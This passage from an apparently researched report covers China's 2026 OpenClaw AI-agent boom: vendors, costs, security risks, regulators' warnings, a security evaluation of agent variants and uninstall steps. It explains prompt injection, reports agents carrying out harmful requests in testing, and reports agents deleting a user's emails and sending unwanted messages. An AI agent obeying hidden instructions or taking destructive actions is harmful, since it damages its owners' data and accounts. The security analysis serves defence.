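Tencent had more to sell than any of its rivals. Lighthouse was for developers, QClaw for individuals and WorkBuddy for businesses, according to Dolphin Research, an investment research service that summarised the company's March earnings call. Sun (2026), in a later article, says WorkBuddy is for small and medium-sized teams and adds ADP, a platform on which larger companies build their own agents.

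The people involved describe a less orderly origin for this range than Sun's first article, which treats it as a clever plan to divide up the market. The Information, an American technology news site, traces QClaw to Shuyu Zhang, a product manager who had recently joined Tencent. Zhang became obsessed with OpenClaw soon after it took off in January and quickly thought of a version people could install with one click and control through WeChat. The team responsible for PC Manager, Tencent's security and maintenance program for Windows, then produced QClaw. WorkBuddy came from the coding-tool team, and Lighthouse belonged to the cloud business.

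In the 12 March interview that Cheng wrote up, Zhong Yucheng of the cloud business said the product teams began coordinating after the installation day in Shenzhen attracted so much attention. Ding Ning, who heads Tencent Cloud's AI products for developers, said the company had planned to release WorkBuddy in mid-March and brought it forward because of the craze. Tencent probably had several teams working on agents separately, then presented their products as a family once the public was interested. The division into user groups seems to have come after the products, though it was still useful to customers.

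Tencent's best-known figure from this period is that more than 100,000 customers had used Lighthouse to deploy OpenClaw by about 10 March, as both Caixin and Sun reported. The number is plausible for a company of Tencent's size, but it covers everyone who set up an agent, including people who took a cheap first month and never came back. The security company SecurityScorecard found 85,000 active installations across China in mid-March, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. An outside count like that can miss well-protected servers, so it doesn't disprove Tencent's figure, but it is a reason not to assume that every Lighthouse customer counted had a working agent.

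Sun writes that Tencent's real profit is the server rent, but the rent can't have been very important by itself. If all 100,000 customers paid 50 yuan a month for a year, Tencent would take in 60 million yuan (about $8.6 million). That is less than a hundredth of one percent of its 2025 revenue, which was 751.8 billion yuan according to Caixin's *Tencent to Launch Hunyuan 3.0 in April, Build WeChat AI Agent* (2026). Even if the average customer paid ten times as much, the rent would be less than a tenth of one percent of revenue.

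The rent was also tiny compared with what Tencent was spending on AI. KrASIA's *Tencent beats Q4 expectations, but rising AI costs weigh on outlook* reported that Tencent's new AI products cost 18 billion yuan in 2025 and that the company expected to more than double that amount in 2026. Tencent was asking shareholders to treat this spending as an investment that would pay off later, and in its annual results it named WorkBuddy and QClaw among the "encouraging early signs" that it would. A queue of 1,000 people outside its headquarters did more to support that case than the fees those people would pay.

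Tencent's larger aim was to build its own agent inside WeChat. The Information reported on 10 March, citing four people familiar with the project, that Tencent was secretly building one to overtake Alibaba and ByteDance. Tencent confirmed on its 18 March earnings call that it was developing a WeChat agent. The same day, it moved QClaw's entry point in WeChat to a mini program, a small app that runs inside WeChat, through which users could send files to and from their computers. Through QClaw, Tencent could learn what people would ask an agent to do from WeChat before it finished the official one.

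Sun saw a weakness in the plan because WorkBuddy depended on other companies' models, such as Kimi and DeepSeek. If Tencent's own models could not do the work, another company would supply the most valuable part of its product. Tencent has since dealt with much of this problem. AlphaSense's *Tencent Holdings Ltd Earnings*, a summary of Tencent's second-quarter 2026 results, describes Tencent's Hunyuan 3 as one of the three most used models on OpenRouter and notes that Tencent was building it into WorkBuddy.

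### The dispute over SkillHub

One of Tencent's free offers, a website called SkillHub, annoyed OpenClaw's creator, Steinberger. It opened with more than 13,000 skills for OpenClaw, copied from ClawHub. When a user of the social network X pointed this out to him on 12 March, Steinberger agreed and added that he had once received an email complaining that ClawHub's limits on automated requests made it too slow to copy. "They copy yet they don't support the project in any way," he wrote, as quoted in Caixin's *Tencent Denies Copying Claims by OpenClaw Creator* (2026).

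Tencent replied the same day that SkillHub was a local mirror for users in China and always credited ClawHub as the source. According to TechNode's *Tencent responds to OpenClaw SkillHub dispute* (2026), Tencent said SkillHub had delivered about 180 GB to users in its first week while taking only about 1 GB from ClawHub. In the interview with Cheng, Zhong's reasons for having such a site were that Chinese users often could not reach the foreign one and that Tencent could filter out skills that broke the rules.

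ClawHub's licence lets anyone reuse its contents, so Tencent was allowed to copy them. Steinberger's complaint was about money and effort. Tech Newsday's *Tencent backs OpenClaw after scraping dispute with creator* (2026) reported that Tencent's activity had pushed his server costs into five figures. That is hard to reconcile with 1 GB of downloads, which would cost very little. According to TechNode, Steinberger blamed heavy automated requests in general, and the part of the email he quoted did not name a company. Perhaps many people were copying ClawHub, and Tencent got the blame because it was the largest and had made its copy public.

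Tencent's numbers are not entirely clear either. Tencent described SkillHub's first week of traffic on 12 March, but the blogger Vonng, who was scornful of the whole project, dates the site's launch to 11 March. It may have been running before anyone outside noticed it.

The quarrel ended quickly. Steinberger shared a message on 15 March welcoming Tencent as a sponsor, and a day later the company was on OpenClaw's official list of sponsors, as Caixin's *Tencent Joins OpenClaw Sponsors After Data-Scraping Spat With Founder* (2026) reported. The sponsorship answered his complaint about support, but ByteDance, not Tencent, hosted the official mirror in April.

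### Widening access or buying customers

There is a good case that the companies made agents available to people who would otherwise have gone without. A beginner who would have paid a stranger 500 yuan in early March could have an agent for 9.9 yuan a few days later. The Council on Foreign Relations credits fierce competition between China's big platforms with spreading agents faster than in the United States, where no company offered one-click links to the main chat apps. China Briefing's *China Agentic AI OpenClaw Boom* (2026) also points to cheap models and competition between cloud providers. Zhong defended the retired engineer and the mother with the pushchair against people online who mocked them for queuing, and said that just trying an agent put them ahead of most people. He works for Tencent, but he could still be right.

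The companies later withdrew some of their cheap offers, which is part of the evidence that they had been using them to win customers. Alibaba's Coding Plan cost $10 a month for Lite and $50 for Pro, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Coding Plan overview*, last updated on 17 March. A later edition of the same page says that Alibaba closed Lite to new subscribers on 20 March and stopped renewals on 13 April. ByteDance also ended its offer of free ArkClaw for Pro subscribers, in a notice headed *Coding Plan Pro 套餐赠送 ArkClaw 活动下线公告*. Companies whose main aim was to get agents to as many people as possible would have tried harder to keep the cheapest plans. Even if Alibaba dropped Lite because agents used more computing power than $10 could cover, the low price would still have been a way of attracting customers.

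Both explanations can be true, since a company can only sell tokens to people who have an agent. But they lead to different expectations about what happens once customers have settled in and the price goes up. The comparison with PHS is weakest here, because OpenClaw users can move their files to another host, while a PHS handset was no use on an ordinary mobile network. Volcengine has instructions for moving an existing OpenClaw into ArkClaw, and Moonshot lets people link one they already run. As long as several hosts compete for the same customers, none of them can raise its price much.

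Changing the chat app is much harder. The shop owner could move her agent from ArkClaw to Lighthouse in an afternoon and keep talking to it in Feishu. To leave Feishu, she would have to persuade everyone she works with to leave too.

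## Running costs and security after setup

Users who rent a model start paying for it once OpenClaw is installed. The program can also open files, run commands and send messages from the user's computer, often without asking first. In March 2026, the bills and this level of access surprised people who had thought setup was the hard part.

### Why an agent uses so many tokens

A language model retains nothing between requests, so OpenClaw has to resend everything with each call. If the instructions, tools and notes come to 10,000 tokens and each step adds 2,000 tokens of emails or other results, the four calls behind the refund spreadsheet send 10,000, 12,000, 14,000 and 16,000 tokens, or 52,000 in all. If the shop owner had pasted the 6,000 tokens of added material into a chatbot, the model would have processed it once. The agent uses almost nine times as many tokens, which is within the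 Council on Foreign Relations' range of five to thirty times.

Longer jobs cost disproportionately more. With *b* tokens at the start and *a* tokens added at each step, *n* calls send *nb* + *an*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens, and the second term grows with the square of the number of steps. A 40-step job would send 1.96 million tokens, about 38 times as many as the four-step job. Real bills rise less steeply, because OpenClaw shortens long conversations and many providers charge less for text they have just processed. But an agent that gets stuck and keeps retrying can spend a lot of money while its owner is away.

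OpenClaw also calls the model without being asked, because a feature called the heartbeat wakes the agent at intervals to check for work. Shanghai Jian Qiao University's *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示* ("Notice on using the OpenClaw agent safely"), from March, warns that these checks use tokens while the owner is idle, and that one exchange can take more than 10,000. If each check used 10,000 tokens and ran every half hour, the heartbeat alone would use 14.4 million tokens in a month, most of the 20 million free tokens that, according to SUFE, came with a new Zhipu account.

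### What people reported paying

The best-known bill of the craze was 1,172 yuan (about $169) for six hours. *花500元安装的“龙虾”，有人已经花199元卸载了* attributes it to a user's online post but doesn't identify the user, model or task.

Prices that Yang Fangxian gave Caixin allow a rough check of the 1,172-yuan bill. At $9 for two tasks with a foreign model, it would pay for about 38 tasks, or one every ten minutes, which a busy agent could manage. A Chinese model, at 1 yuan for two tasks, would have to complete more than 2,300 to cost that much, or one every nine seconds. If the bill is real, the user had probably chosen an expensive model or left the agent stuck in a loop. Either way, the bill is a poor guide to what a beginner using DeepSeek or GLM would spend.

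Yuan Guoxing's estimates, in the Weibo post that Global Voices translated, are more useful because they separate kinds of use. He put a cheap Chinese model at 30 to 80 yuan a month, which he thought was barely enough to keep OpenClaw running. Real work cost from tens of yuan to more than a hundred a day, and a top foreign model cost hundreds a day. A technical manager interviewed for Huanqiu's *“养龙虾”爆火背后* (2026) ("Behind the craze for 'raising lobsters'") also put moderate use at tens of yuan a day. Neither man published measurements, but their estimates are consistent with each other and with the blogger's finding that 30 yuan a day was too little.

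OpenClaw's creator, Steinberger, ran up a far larger bill. According to PC Gamer's *The creator of OpenClaw used $1,300,000+ of OpenAI tokens in 30 days*, his account showed 603 billion tokens and 7.6 million requests from about 100 coding agents supervised by three people. This isn't comparable to a household's bill, but the average of about 79,000 tokens and 17 cents per request shows how large requests can get.

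### The first month by each route

The table shows the shop owner's estimated spending in her first month. "Light use" is based on Yuan's estimate of 30 to 80 yuan a month. "Regular use" is 30 yuan a day for 30 days, near the low end of what he and the technical manager described. The technicians' prices, from Hao and City News Service, date from 5 March, and the ArkClaw price is from its launch on 9 March. The server rent also comes from Yuan and was published by Global Voices on 6 April.

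The estimates assume that she already owns a suitable laptop, pays nothing extra for electricity and uses a Chinese model. They also assume that a package's credits cost about as much as renting a model directly, which is a guess.

| Route | Setup and hosting (yuan) | Total, light use (yuan) | Total, regular use (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 0 | 30–80 | 900 |
| Technician, remote | 50–300 | 80–380 | 950–1,200 |
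| Technician, home visit | 500 | 530–580 | 1,400 |
| Desktop package | 0 | 0–80 | Up to 900 |
| Hosted, on a rented server | 50–200 | 80–280 | 950–1,100 |
| Hosted, ArkClaw | 9.9 | About 10, within the plan's allowance | Depends on the allowance |

Free credits could lower several of these totals. City News Service described a 499-yuan visit that included a month of tokens, so that customer would have paid 499 yuan in the first month and started paying for model use in the second.

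A regular user who spends 30 yuan a day on the model will have spent more on it than on the 500-yuan home visit by the 17th day. For a light user, 500 yuan would pay for at least six months of a cheap model, so the people who overpaid most for a technician were those who hardly used the agent afterwards.

Buying a separate computer affects the total cost more than the choice of setup route does. Yuan put the price of the cheapest Mac Mini at 4,300 yuan, nearly as much as five months of regular OpenClaw use. Security experts still kept recommending a spare machine.

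### Why agents are hard to secure

An agent needs to open files and run commands to do the work people want from it. Wang Liejun, a security expert at the Chinese company Qi'anxin, told Huanqiu that a skill in OpenClaw could read and write files, run any code and use the network. In his view, that gave one skill more access than most employees have at their companies. Anyone who takes over the agent gets the same access, including to saved passwords and API keys.

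The model receives its owner's instructions in the same stream as the text of emails and web pages, and it can't reliably tell them apart. An attacker who hides an instruction in a web page may therefore get the agent to follow it as if the owner had written it, without having to break in. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), a Bloomberg report, quotes a researcher's phrase, "lethal trifecta", for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. The refund task involves all three, because the agent has access to customers' details, reads messages from strangers and can send email.

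Skills bring in more untrusted text, and sometimes code. A beginner who downloads a skill for tidying invoices can't easily tell whether it also copies keys. Wang advised downloading only from sources that check what they publish, but how much this helps depends on how thorough the checks are.

Some owners also left the agent open to the internet. According to monitoring data cited in the Jian Qiao notice, more than 340,000 OpenClaw installations were exposed worldwide. In *China's OpenClaw users paid to install viral AI agent*, Cao and Jiang cite an expert who said that 40% of the world's OpenClaw-linked "assets" were in China. These two figures and SecurityScorecard's count of 85,000 active installations in China probably cover different things, as 40% of 340,000 would be 136,000.

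Chinese warnings often blamed the default settings. *关于OpenClaw等开源AI智能体网络安全风险排查*, a checklist for staff and students at the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, states that OpenClaw's gateway did not require a login by default. Yet the March 2026 setup wizard limited the gateway to connections from the same computer and generated an access code. Part of the difference is that older versions of the gateway listened on every network connection, according to the Jian Qiao notice. Rented servers and guides that taught readers to open the gateway probably explain much of the rest. A beginner who installed OpenClaw in March and kept the wizard's settings was in less danger from strangers than the warnings suggest, but was still exposed to bad skills and hidden instructions.

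The company that supplies the model is another risk. It receives everything the agent reads, and the Jian Qiao notice warns that a dishonest supplier could also tell the agent to run harmful commands. A large company with a reputation to lose is unlikely to do this, but the risk is a good reason to avoid unknown resellers of cheap tokens, even if their prices are tempting after the first bill.

### Recorded cases

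There are fewer recorded incidents than warnings, and in the best-known ones the agent did the damage without any attacker. Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment and safety at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, lost more than 200 emails when her agent got out of control, according to the Guiyang newspaper. City News Service mentions a user who reportedly lost all their emails, which may be a less precise account of the same event. The Star reported that another user's agent sent hundreds of unwanted messages after gaining access to Apple's iMessage.

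Yue's case is more worrying for beginners because she is an expert in preventing this kind of mistake. According to the Jian Qiao notice, such errors are especially noticeable with smaller or older models, so a user who picks the cheapest model to save on tokens may lose files.

Researchers also found serious weaknesses before anyone showed that criminals had used them. The Australian firm Dvuln demonstrated that an attacker could reach account credentials, API keys and months of private messages. On 9 March the Western Australian government's security operations centre (WASOC) warned of a critical flaw that let a malicious website take over the agent without the user doing anything. WASOC's *OpenClaw Critical Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists every version before 2026.1.29 as vulnerable and reports no attacks on the government's networks. Anyone who installed the current version in March already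 had the fix. Some of the earliest Lighthouse customers, whose servers came with the agent in late January, may not have had it until they updated.

### Hired installers and fake downloads

The Jian Qiao notice warns that untrustworthy installers could steal the keys they see during setup or plant malicious software. It does not describe a case in which this happened.

The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because a customer whose key has leaked may notice only a higher bill and would have trouble telling the installer's use of the key from the agent's. Replacing the key afterwards stops that kind of theft, but wiping the computer is the only dependable remedy for a hidden program.

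Fake versions of the software are another danger. ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team, wrote on 25 February that criminals had run impersonation campaigns against the project while it was called Moltbot. The project had three names in one week, which made impersonation easier because users could not be sure which website was real. The Jian Qiao notice warned readers not to click on links that offered to "optimise" OpenClaw or provide advanced skills.

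| Route | Who else handles the keys | Can strangers reach the agent? | What a bad instruction can damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | The model's supplier | Not with the wizard's settings; possibly after following an unsafe guide | Anything the user can open on the laptop |
| Technician | The supplier and the installer | Depends on the installer, who may also keep remote access | Anything the user can open on the laptop |
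| Desktop package | The package's maker | Depends on the maker's settings | Folders and accounts the user has opened to it |
| Hosted version | The host | Depends on the host's protection | Uploaded files and connected accounts |

The main advantage of a package or a hosted version, shown in the last column, is that it limits how much a mistake can affect. This advantage shrinks each time the user connects another account.

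### How the authorities responded

China's industry ministry issued the first warning on 5 February, a month before the Shenzhen queue. Reuters' *China warns of security risks linked to OpenClaw open-source AI agent* (2026) reports that the ministry had found "high security risks" in some installations because of default or badly chosen settings. VOI's *China Warns of OpenClaw Security Threat* quotes the ministry as finding "inadequate security configurations". The ministry did not ban the software. Most Chinese users were then programmers, who could act on the warning.

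The next major warning came on 10 March from CNCERT, the national internet emergency centre. Liao and Chen (2026), in *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw*, report that CNCERT considered the default security so weak that an attacker who got in could easily take full control. The Guiyang newspaper printed the text. CNCERT warned of hidden instructions, accidental deletion, malicious skills and flaws in the program. It told users to keep the gateway off the public internet, isolate the agent, keep logs, avoid storing keys as plain text and install security updates. Most people who had paid for an installation a few days earlier could not have followed this advice without paying again.

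Over the same days, government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices about OpenClaw. The Star reported this on 11 March, citing unnamed people who knew of the notices. Some notices banned the software from office computers and from personal phones on the company's network, and one person said the ban extended to the families of military personnel. Other notices only required approval in advance. Several organisations told staff to report existing installations so they could be checked and possibly removed. The reported rules varied from one workplace to another, although the Tom's Hardware headline *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* suggests a single national ban. Private users like the shop owner could keep using the software.

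The industry ministry's vulnerability database also published instructions that week. According to Tom's Hardware, it told people to run only the latest official version, give the agent as few permissions as possible and keep its logs on. It told them not to use third-party mirror versions, administrator accounts during installation or skills that ask for passwords. It also warned that connecting a chat app could give the agent too much power to read, change and delete files.

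Beginners in China would have found parts of this hard to follow, because OpenClaw was difficult to install without mirrors, and without chat apps they couldn't have messaged it while travelling.

On 22 March CNCERT and the Cyberspace Security Association of China published a fuller guide, with separate advice for individuals, companies, cloud providers and developers. Cui (2026), in *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*, reports that individuals should use a dedicated device, a virtual machine or a container rather than their everyday work computer. They should not run the agent as an administrator or let it handle sensitive personal data. This is sound advice, but the refund spreadsheet contains customers' names, orders and payments, so under a strict reading the shop owner should not give that job to OpenClaw, even on a spare machine.

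Cui also mentions a 13 March alert from a centre under the Ministry of Public Security, which had found many installations directly exposed to the internet. At the same time, local governments were offering subsidies for the same software. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China told Bloomberg that Chinese regulators usually respond to new technology extraordinarily fast, but that people were taking up agents even faster.

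Standards followed more slowly. In mid-March the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, began drafting requirements for "Claw" products. Cao and Jiang report that these would cover users' ability to manage the products' permissions and follow their actions. The national committee for information security standards consulted on a draft guide from 31 March to 15 April, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity standard practice guidelines for deployment and use of openclaw-type intelligent agents* (2026). CNCERT issued another advisory on 17 April.

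Xiaomi then announced that miclaw, its phone agent, was among the first to pass CAICT's test for smartphone assistants. TechNode's *Xiaomi miclaw becomes one of the first to pass China's CAICT mobile* (2026) calls this regulatory approval, which seems too strong, since an institute did the evaluation and Xiaomi itself announced the result. GMT8 Press' *China Information and Communications Research Institute initiates the first batch of credible* (2026) reported on 21 April that CAICT had started testing skills as well, using 15 indicators and more than 70 items. These tests could eventually help people who can't inspect a skill themselves, but they came about six weeks after the March rush.

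By May the Chinese government had widened its approach from OpenClaw to agents in general. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reported national guidelines on 8 May from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main planning commission and a third agency. The guidelines were meant to both promote and regulate agents. Similarly, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026), issued on 28 May, acknowledged real productivity gains alongside serious risks.

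### Were the packages safer?

Global Voices reports that the official warnings pushed many users towards Chinese packages and hosted versions, which they thought were safer or better controlled. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, April 2026) gives reasons to doubt this. The researchers, from Xidian University and the state-owned telecoms company China Unicom, tested OpenClaw and five Chinese products built on it.

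They wrote 205 harmful requests in 13 categories, which follow the stages of a typical cyberattack from gathering information to causing damage. They gave each agent the requests and counted a request as a successful attack if the agent carried it out. They ran the original with two different models.

The table uses the paper's counts. The last column leaves out 43 tests in the two categories that cover gathering information about a computer or network. Many of those requests look like ordinary troubleshooting, so it may be appropriate for an agent to agree to them.

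| Agent | Model, where named | Successful attacks out of 205 | Share | Share without information-gathering tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QClaw | Claude Sonnet 4 | 113 | 55% | 46% |
| AutoClaw | GLM-4.6V | 102 | 50% | 41% |
| Kimi Claw | Kimi K2.5 | 84 | 41% | 31% |
| ArkClaw | – | 61 | 30% | 20% |
| OpenClaw | Kimi K2.5 | 50 | 24% | 15% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.4 mini | 40 | 20% | 9% |
| MaxClaw | – | 33 | 16% | 7% |

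The paper's summary gives slightly lower percentages, such as 54.85% for QClaw, apparently because the researchers divided by 206. The ranking is the same with or without the information-gathering tests. Both desktop packages did worse than every hosted version, and only MaxClaw did better than the original.

QClaw did worst at protecting the data users would most want to keep safe. It carried out 12 of 14 requests aimed at passwords and keys, and 12 of 15 aimed at sending data out. The original OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 mini carried out none of these. AutoClaw carried out 8 of the requests aimed at passwords and keys and 2 of those aimed at sending data out.

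These figures measure what an agent does once a harmful request reaches it. An attacker would first have to get one there, so the 55% figure is not a QClaw user's chance of being hacked. The reported total of about 1,200 rounds works out to roughly one attempt per test and product, but the same agent may refuse a request one day and accept it the next. Keeping QClaw's recommended approval step for high-risk actions might have stopped some of the attacks.

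The choice of models is a bigger problem for the ranking. Wang and colleagues say QClaw comes with Kimi and can switch to DeepSeek, GLM or Qwen, but they report its results with Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic does not offer in mainland China. They tested AutoClaw with GLM-4.6V, but its preset model in March was Pony-Alpha-2. The two worst scores may therefore not apply to the versions Chinese beginners were using.

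In the only comparison that uses the same model, Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's hosted Kimi Claw carried out 84 of the requests and the original carried out 50. The researchers attribute the gap to Kimi Claw's looser controls and its greater ability to carry on through several steps. The gap is too large to put down to luck, but Kimi Claw did not do worse in every category. It refused all 15 requests to send data out, while the original carried out three.

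The evaluation is good evidence that convenient packaging did not make an agent refuse harmful requests. In one fair comparison, the packaged product was clearly more likely to carry them out. The evaluation is much weaker evidence that QClaw was the most dangerous product to own.

### What the makers promised

Tencent based its claim that QClaw was safe partly on a sandbox from version 18 of its PC Manager program. Wang and colleagues say this sandbox strictly isolates the agent's core from outside threats. They also report that QClaw is well protected at the stage where it runs commands, with only 20% of attacks succeeding. That figure appears to be a mistake. Across the five categories they assign to this stage, 47 of 84 attacks succeeded, or 56%. The 17 out of 84 printed for QClaw is the same as MaxClaw's result and was probably copied from it.

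Even a working sandbox may not prevent this kind of harm, because the shop owner has to give the agent access to her documents and mailbox before it can help her. If the agent follows a bad instruction, it can misuse both without leaving the sandbox. OpenClaw 2.0 still left its own sandbox off by default in August, so a package that turned one on did add some protection.

Qihoo 360 made the boldest promises, but within days of launching Security Claw it had to explain the private key in its installer. At the launch, its founder, Zhou Hongyi, said the product would not delete data and would never leak passwords or private information, according to Index.vn's *Qihoo 360 launches AI-powered tool to patch OpenClaw vulnerabilities*. No maker of an agent could honestly guarantee that, and Zhou himself had warned that an AI's errors might wipe a user's whole C drive, the main disk on a Windows computer.

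The danger from the leak depends on what the key protected. In its warnings, DomainTools assumed that the client used the key to contact 360's servers. Coinlive reported 360's reply that the key's address pointed back to the user's own computer and offered no outside service. 360 accepted that interception had been possible in theory but called the actual risk limited. If 360 was right about the address, most of the scenarios DomainTools described would have been much harder to carry out. Anybody could have checked the claim with a simple address lookup, so 360 had little to gain by inventing it.

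The key should not have been in a public installer in either case, especially one from a security company. 360 did replace the certificate four days after it took effect. Someone who bought a bad installation on Xianyu had no security researchers looking for the fault and was unlikely to get it fixed that quickly.

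## Removing OpenClaw and paying for its removal

By 10 March 2026, four days after the queue in Shenzhen, sellers were offering to remove OpenClaw for a fee. Official warnings and stories of huge bills had frightened some people who had just installed it. They could remove it themselves for free by following the project's instructions, which had been available since January and were in the Chinese documentation by 3 February.

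### The official procedure

In March, OpenClaw's *Uninstall* (2026) listed six steps for removing the agent by hand:

1. Stop the gateway with `openclaw gateway stop`.

2. Remove its background service with `openclaw gateway uninstall`, so that the operating system no longer tries to start it.

3. Delete the settings and stored data. In a standard installation they are in a folder called `.openclaw` inside the user's home folder, and `rm -rf ~/.openclaw` deletes them on a Mac or Linux. The command bypasses the recycle bin, so a typing mistake can be costly.

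4. Delete the workspace, the folder that contains the agent's notes and skills.

5. Remove the command-line program. For anyone who used npm or the install script, the command is `npm rm -g openclaw`.

6. On a Mac, delete the OpenClaw app from the Applications folder, if there is one.

The order matters because the commands that stop the gateway and remove its service belong to the program that `npm rm` deletes.

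OpenClaw described deleting the workspace as optional, but the default workspace is inside `.openclaw`, so anyone who had followed the instructions that far had already deleted it. *OpenClaw Docker* lists what they would lose, including the agent's long-term memory and a file of personal information about its owner. The current instructions, in OpenClaw's *Uninstall*, correct this by telling users to move the workspace elsewhere first if they want to keep it.

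Some users run separate agents through a feature called profiles. Each profile has its own folder, with a name such as `.openclaw-work`, and the user has to delete every one of these folders. Files that the agent saved elsewhere, like the refund spreadsheet on the shop owner's desktop, stay where they are.

### What the built-in command removes

The command `openclaw uninstall` carries out most of the removal. A guide published on Tencent Cloud's developer site on 11 March, *OpenClaw 卸载不完全?* ("OpenClaw not fully uninstalled?"), shows the menu the command opened at the time. The menu listed the gateway service, the settings and data, the workspace, and the Mac app, with the first three already selected. The user pressed Enter to accept the selection and again to confirm.

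The command left the command-line program in place, so `openclaw --version` might still print a version number such as 2026.3.7. This alarmed people who thought the removal had failed, but the remaining program does nothing unless someone runs it. `npm rm -g openclaw` removes it.

OpenClaw has since changed the uninstall menu to preselect only the gateway service, according to its *Uninstall CLI*. Someone who follows an old guide and presses Enter will therefore stop the agent but leave its saved conversations and any keys in its settings on the disk. To remove everything except the command-line program, the user has to select the other parts or type `openclaw uninstall --all`. Adding `--dry-run` lists what the command would delete without deleting it. If the command cannot safely stop the gateway, it now keeps the data rather than deleting files that a running agent is still using.

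The project also added a backup command, `openclaw backup create`, on 8 March. It helps users who might want the agent back, but the backup may contain the credentials they are trying to delete.

### Deleting the program first

The usual mistake is to start with `npm rm -g openclaw`, the normal way to uninstall an npm package. This removes the `openclaw` command, but a gateway that is already running can keep running without its files. It may continue to answer messages and use tokens.

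*OpenClaw 彻底卸载指南* ("Guide to completely uninstalling OpenClaw") warns that the gateway starts again when the computer restarts. That should happen only if another copy of the program is still on the computer. Otherwise, the operating system tries to start a file that no longer exists. The consultancy Meta Intelligence describes this on Windows, where a leftover task fails and records an error each time the computer starts. Restarting therefore usually stops the agent but doesn't remove the leftover startup entry.

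The easiest fix is to run `npx -y openclaw uninstall --all --yes --non-interactive`, which downloads a temporary copy of OpenClaw and uses it to remove the service and the data without asking for confirmation. In China the download may stall, as it did during installation. The user can instead remove the service by hand, but has to know where it is.

| System | Service | Where it is | Command that stops or removes it |
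|---|---|---|---|
| Mac | `ai.openclaw.gateway` | `~/Library/LaunchAgents` | `launchctl bootout gui/$UID/ai.openclaw.gateway` |
| Linux | `openclaw-gateway.service` | `~/.config/systemd/user` | `systemctl --user disable --now openclaw-gateway.service` |
| Windows | `OpenClaw Gateway` | Task Scheduler | `schtasks /Delete /F /TN "OpenClaw Gateway"` |

On a Mac or Linux, the user then deletes the service's file from the folder in the table. On Windows, the script that the task starts is in the `.openclaw` folder, so deleting that folder also removes the script.

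The shop owner could easily look for the service in Task Scheduler, because she has a Windows laptop. But she installed OpenClaw inside WSL2, so it runs as a Linux service and Task Scheduler doesn't list it. She has to open the Linux terminal and use the Linux command. If she set up Linux only for OpenClaw, she can instead delete the whole Linux system from PowerShell with `wsl --unregister` followed by its name. That removes the gateway, the data, Node and anything else she kept there.

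OpenClaw's official removal instructions had included a Windows section since 11 January. Meta Intelligence claims that no official Windows guide existed, which makes removal sound harder than it was. It also says that `openclaw gateway uninstall` could leave the scheduled task behind. That is more plausible, and the command in the table removes the task.

### Services left under older names

The project's name changes caused a separate problem, because a new version could install a service under its new name and leave the old service on the computer. Willison found from the project's file history that it had been called Warelay, CLAWDIS, Clawdbot and Moltbot before it became OpenClaw.

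On a Mac, the service's name changed later than the program's. Steinberger settled on OpenClaw on 30 January, but the Mac instructions still called the service `bot.molt.gateway`, after Moltbot, until 25 February. Moltbot's documentation had warned that services beginning `com.clawdbot` might remain from the name before that. The instructions people used in March mentioned leftovers beginning `com.openclaw` but not those with either older name. *OpenClaw 彻底卸载指南* tells Mac users to search the list of services for "openclaw", which would miss the older services.

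Searching for part of each name works better. On a Mac, `launchctl list | grep -E "claw|molt"` should find all of them. On Linux, the equivalent leftover is `clawdbot-gateway.service`, which the current uninstaller finds and removes automatically. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway, service, and security checks*, `openclaw doctor` also finds older services and offers to remove the ones it recognises on a Mac or Linux, but only reports them on Windows. The user has to run this check while OpenClaw is still installed.

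Most people who installed the agent during the March craze would not have had these leftovers, because the names had stopped changing by then. The problem mainly affected the programmers who had installed it in January or February, and they were the users best able to solve it.

### What an uninstaller cannot undo

Removing OpenClaw from a laptop does not cancel anything the user set up on other companies' websites. The API key is the most urgent, because anyone who has stolen it can still use it after it is deleted from the laptop. City News Service's *OpenClaw Frenzy Fades* (2026) reported that a Shenzhen programmer described waking up to a 12,000-yuan bill three days after installing OpenClaw because somebody had stolen his key. The owner has to sign in to the model provider's website and revoke the key there, and should do the same with a key for web search.

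Uninstalling OpenClaw also leaves the Feishu bot in place because, as SUFE's guide shows, the bot exists on Feishu's developer site rather than on the laptop. An installer who kept the App ID and App Secret could still use whatever permissions the bot has, even though it stops replying when the gateway stops and may look deleted. The shop owner should therefore disable or delete the app on Feishu's site. QQ and DingTalk bots also need to be disabled or deleted on their own platforms.

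The agent may also have access to a mailbox, a GitHub account or a calendar. The owner can revoke this access in each account's security settings, usually under a heading like "connected apps". If the agent signed in with an ordinary password, the owner should change it.

Removing OpenClaw from a rented Lighthouse server does not reduce the rent. To stop paying, the customer has to download any files worth keeping, cancel the server and turn off automatic renewal. Monthly model plans and hosted versions such as ArkClaw have to be cancelled separately. Some people run the gateway on a server and connect to it from a laptop. Removing OpenClaw from the laptop leaves the agent's data on the server.

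A technician's remote-control program is separate from OpenClaw, so the customer has to remove it separately after running `openclaw uninstall`. The same is true of any harmful software that came with an add-on. OSV's *MAL-2026-3757* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes an npm package called `claw-subagent-service` that installed its own Windows service with the highest level of access. The service started with the computer and restarted itself after a failure. The entry dates from May, so it isn't evidence of what happened to people in March, but OpenClaw's uninstaller searches for OpenClaw's own gateway and would not be expected to remove a service like this. Someone who suspects such an add-on should back up their documents and reinstall the operating system.

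Lastly, uninstalling OpenClaw does not restore emails that the agent deleted or recall the text it sent to the model's supplier.

### Checking that it has gone

*OpenClaw 卸载不完全?* congratulates readers on a complete removal when the terminal no longer recognises `openclaw`. This is a poor test, because someone who deleted the program first would pass it with the gateway still running. A better check has several parts:

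1. Open a new terminal window and type `openclaw --version`. The command should fail. If it prints a number, there is probably a second installation.

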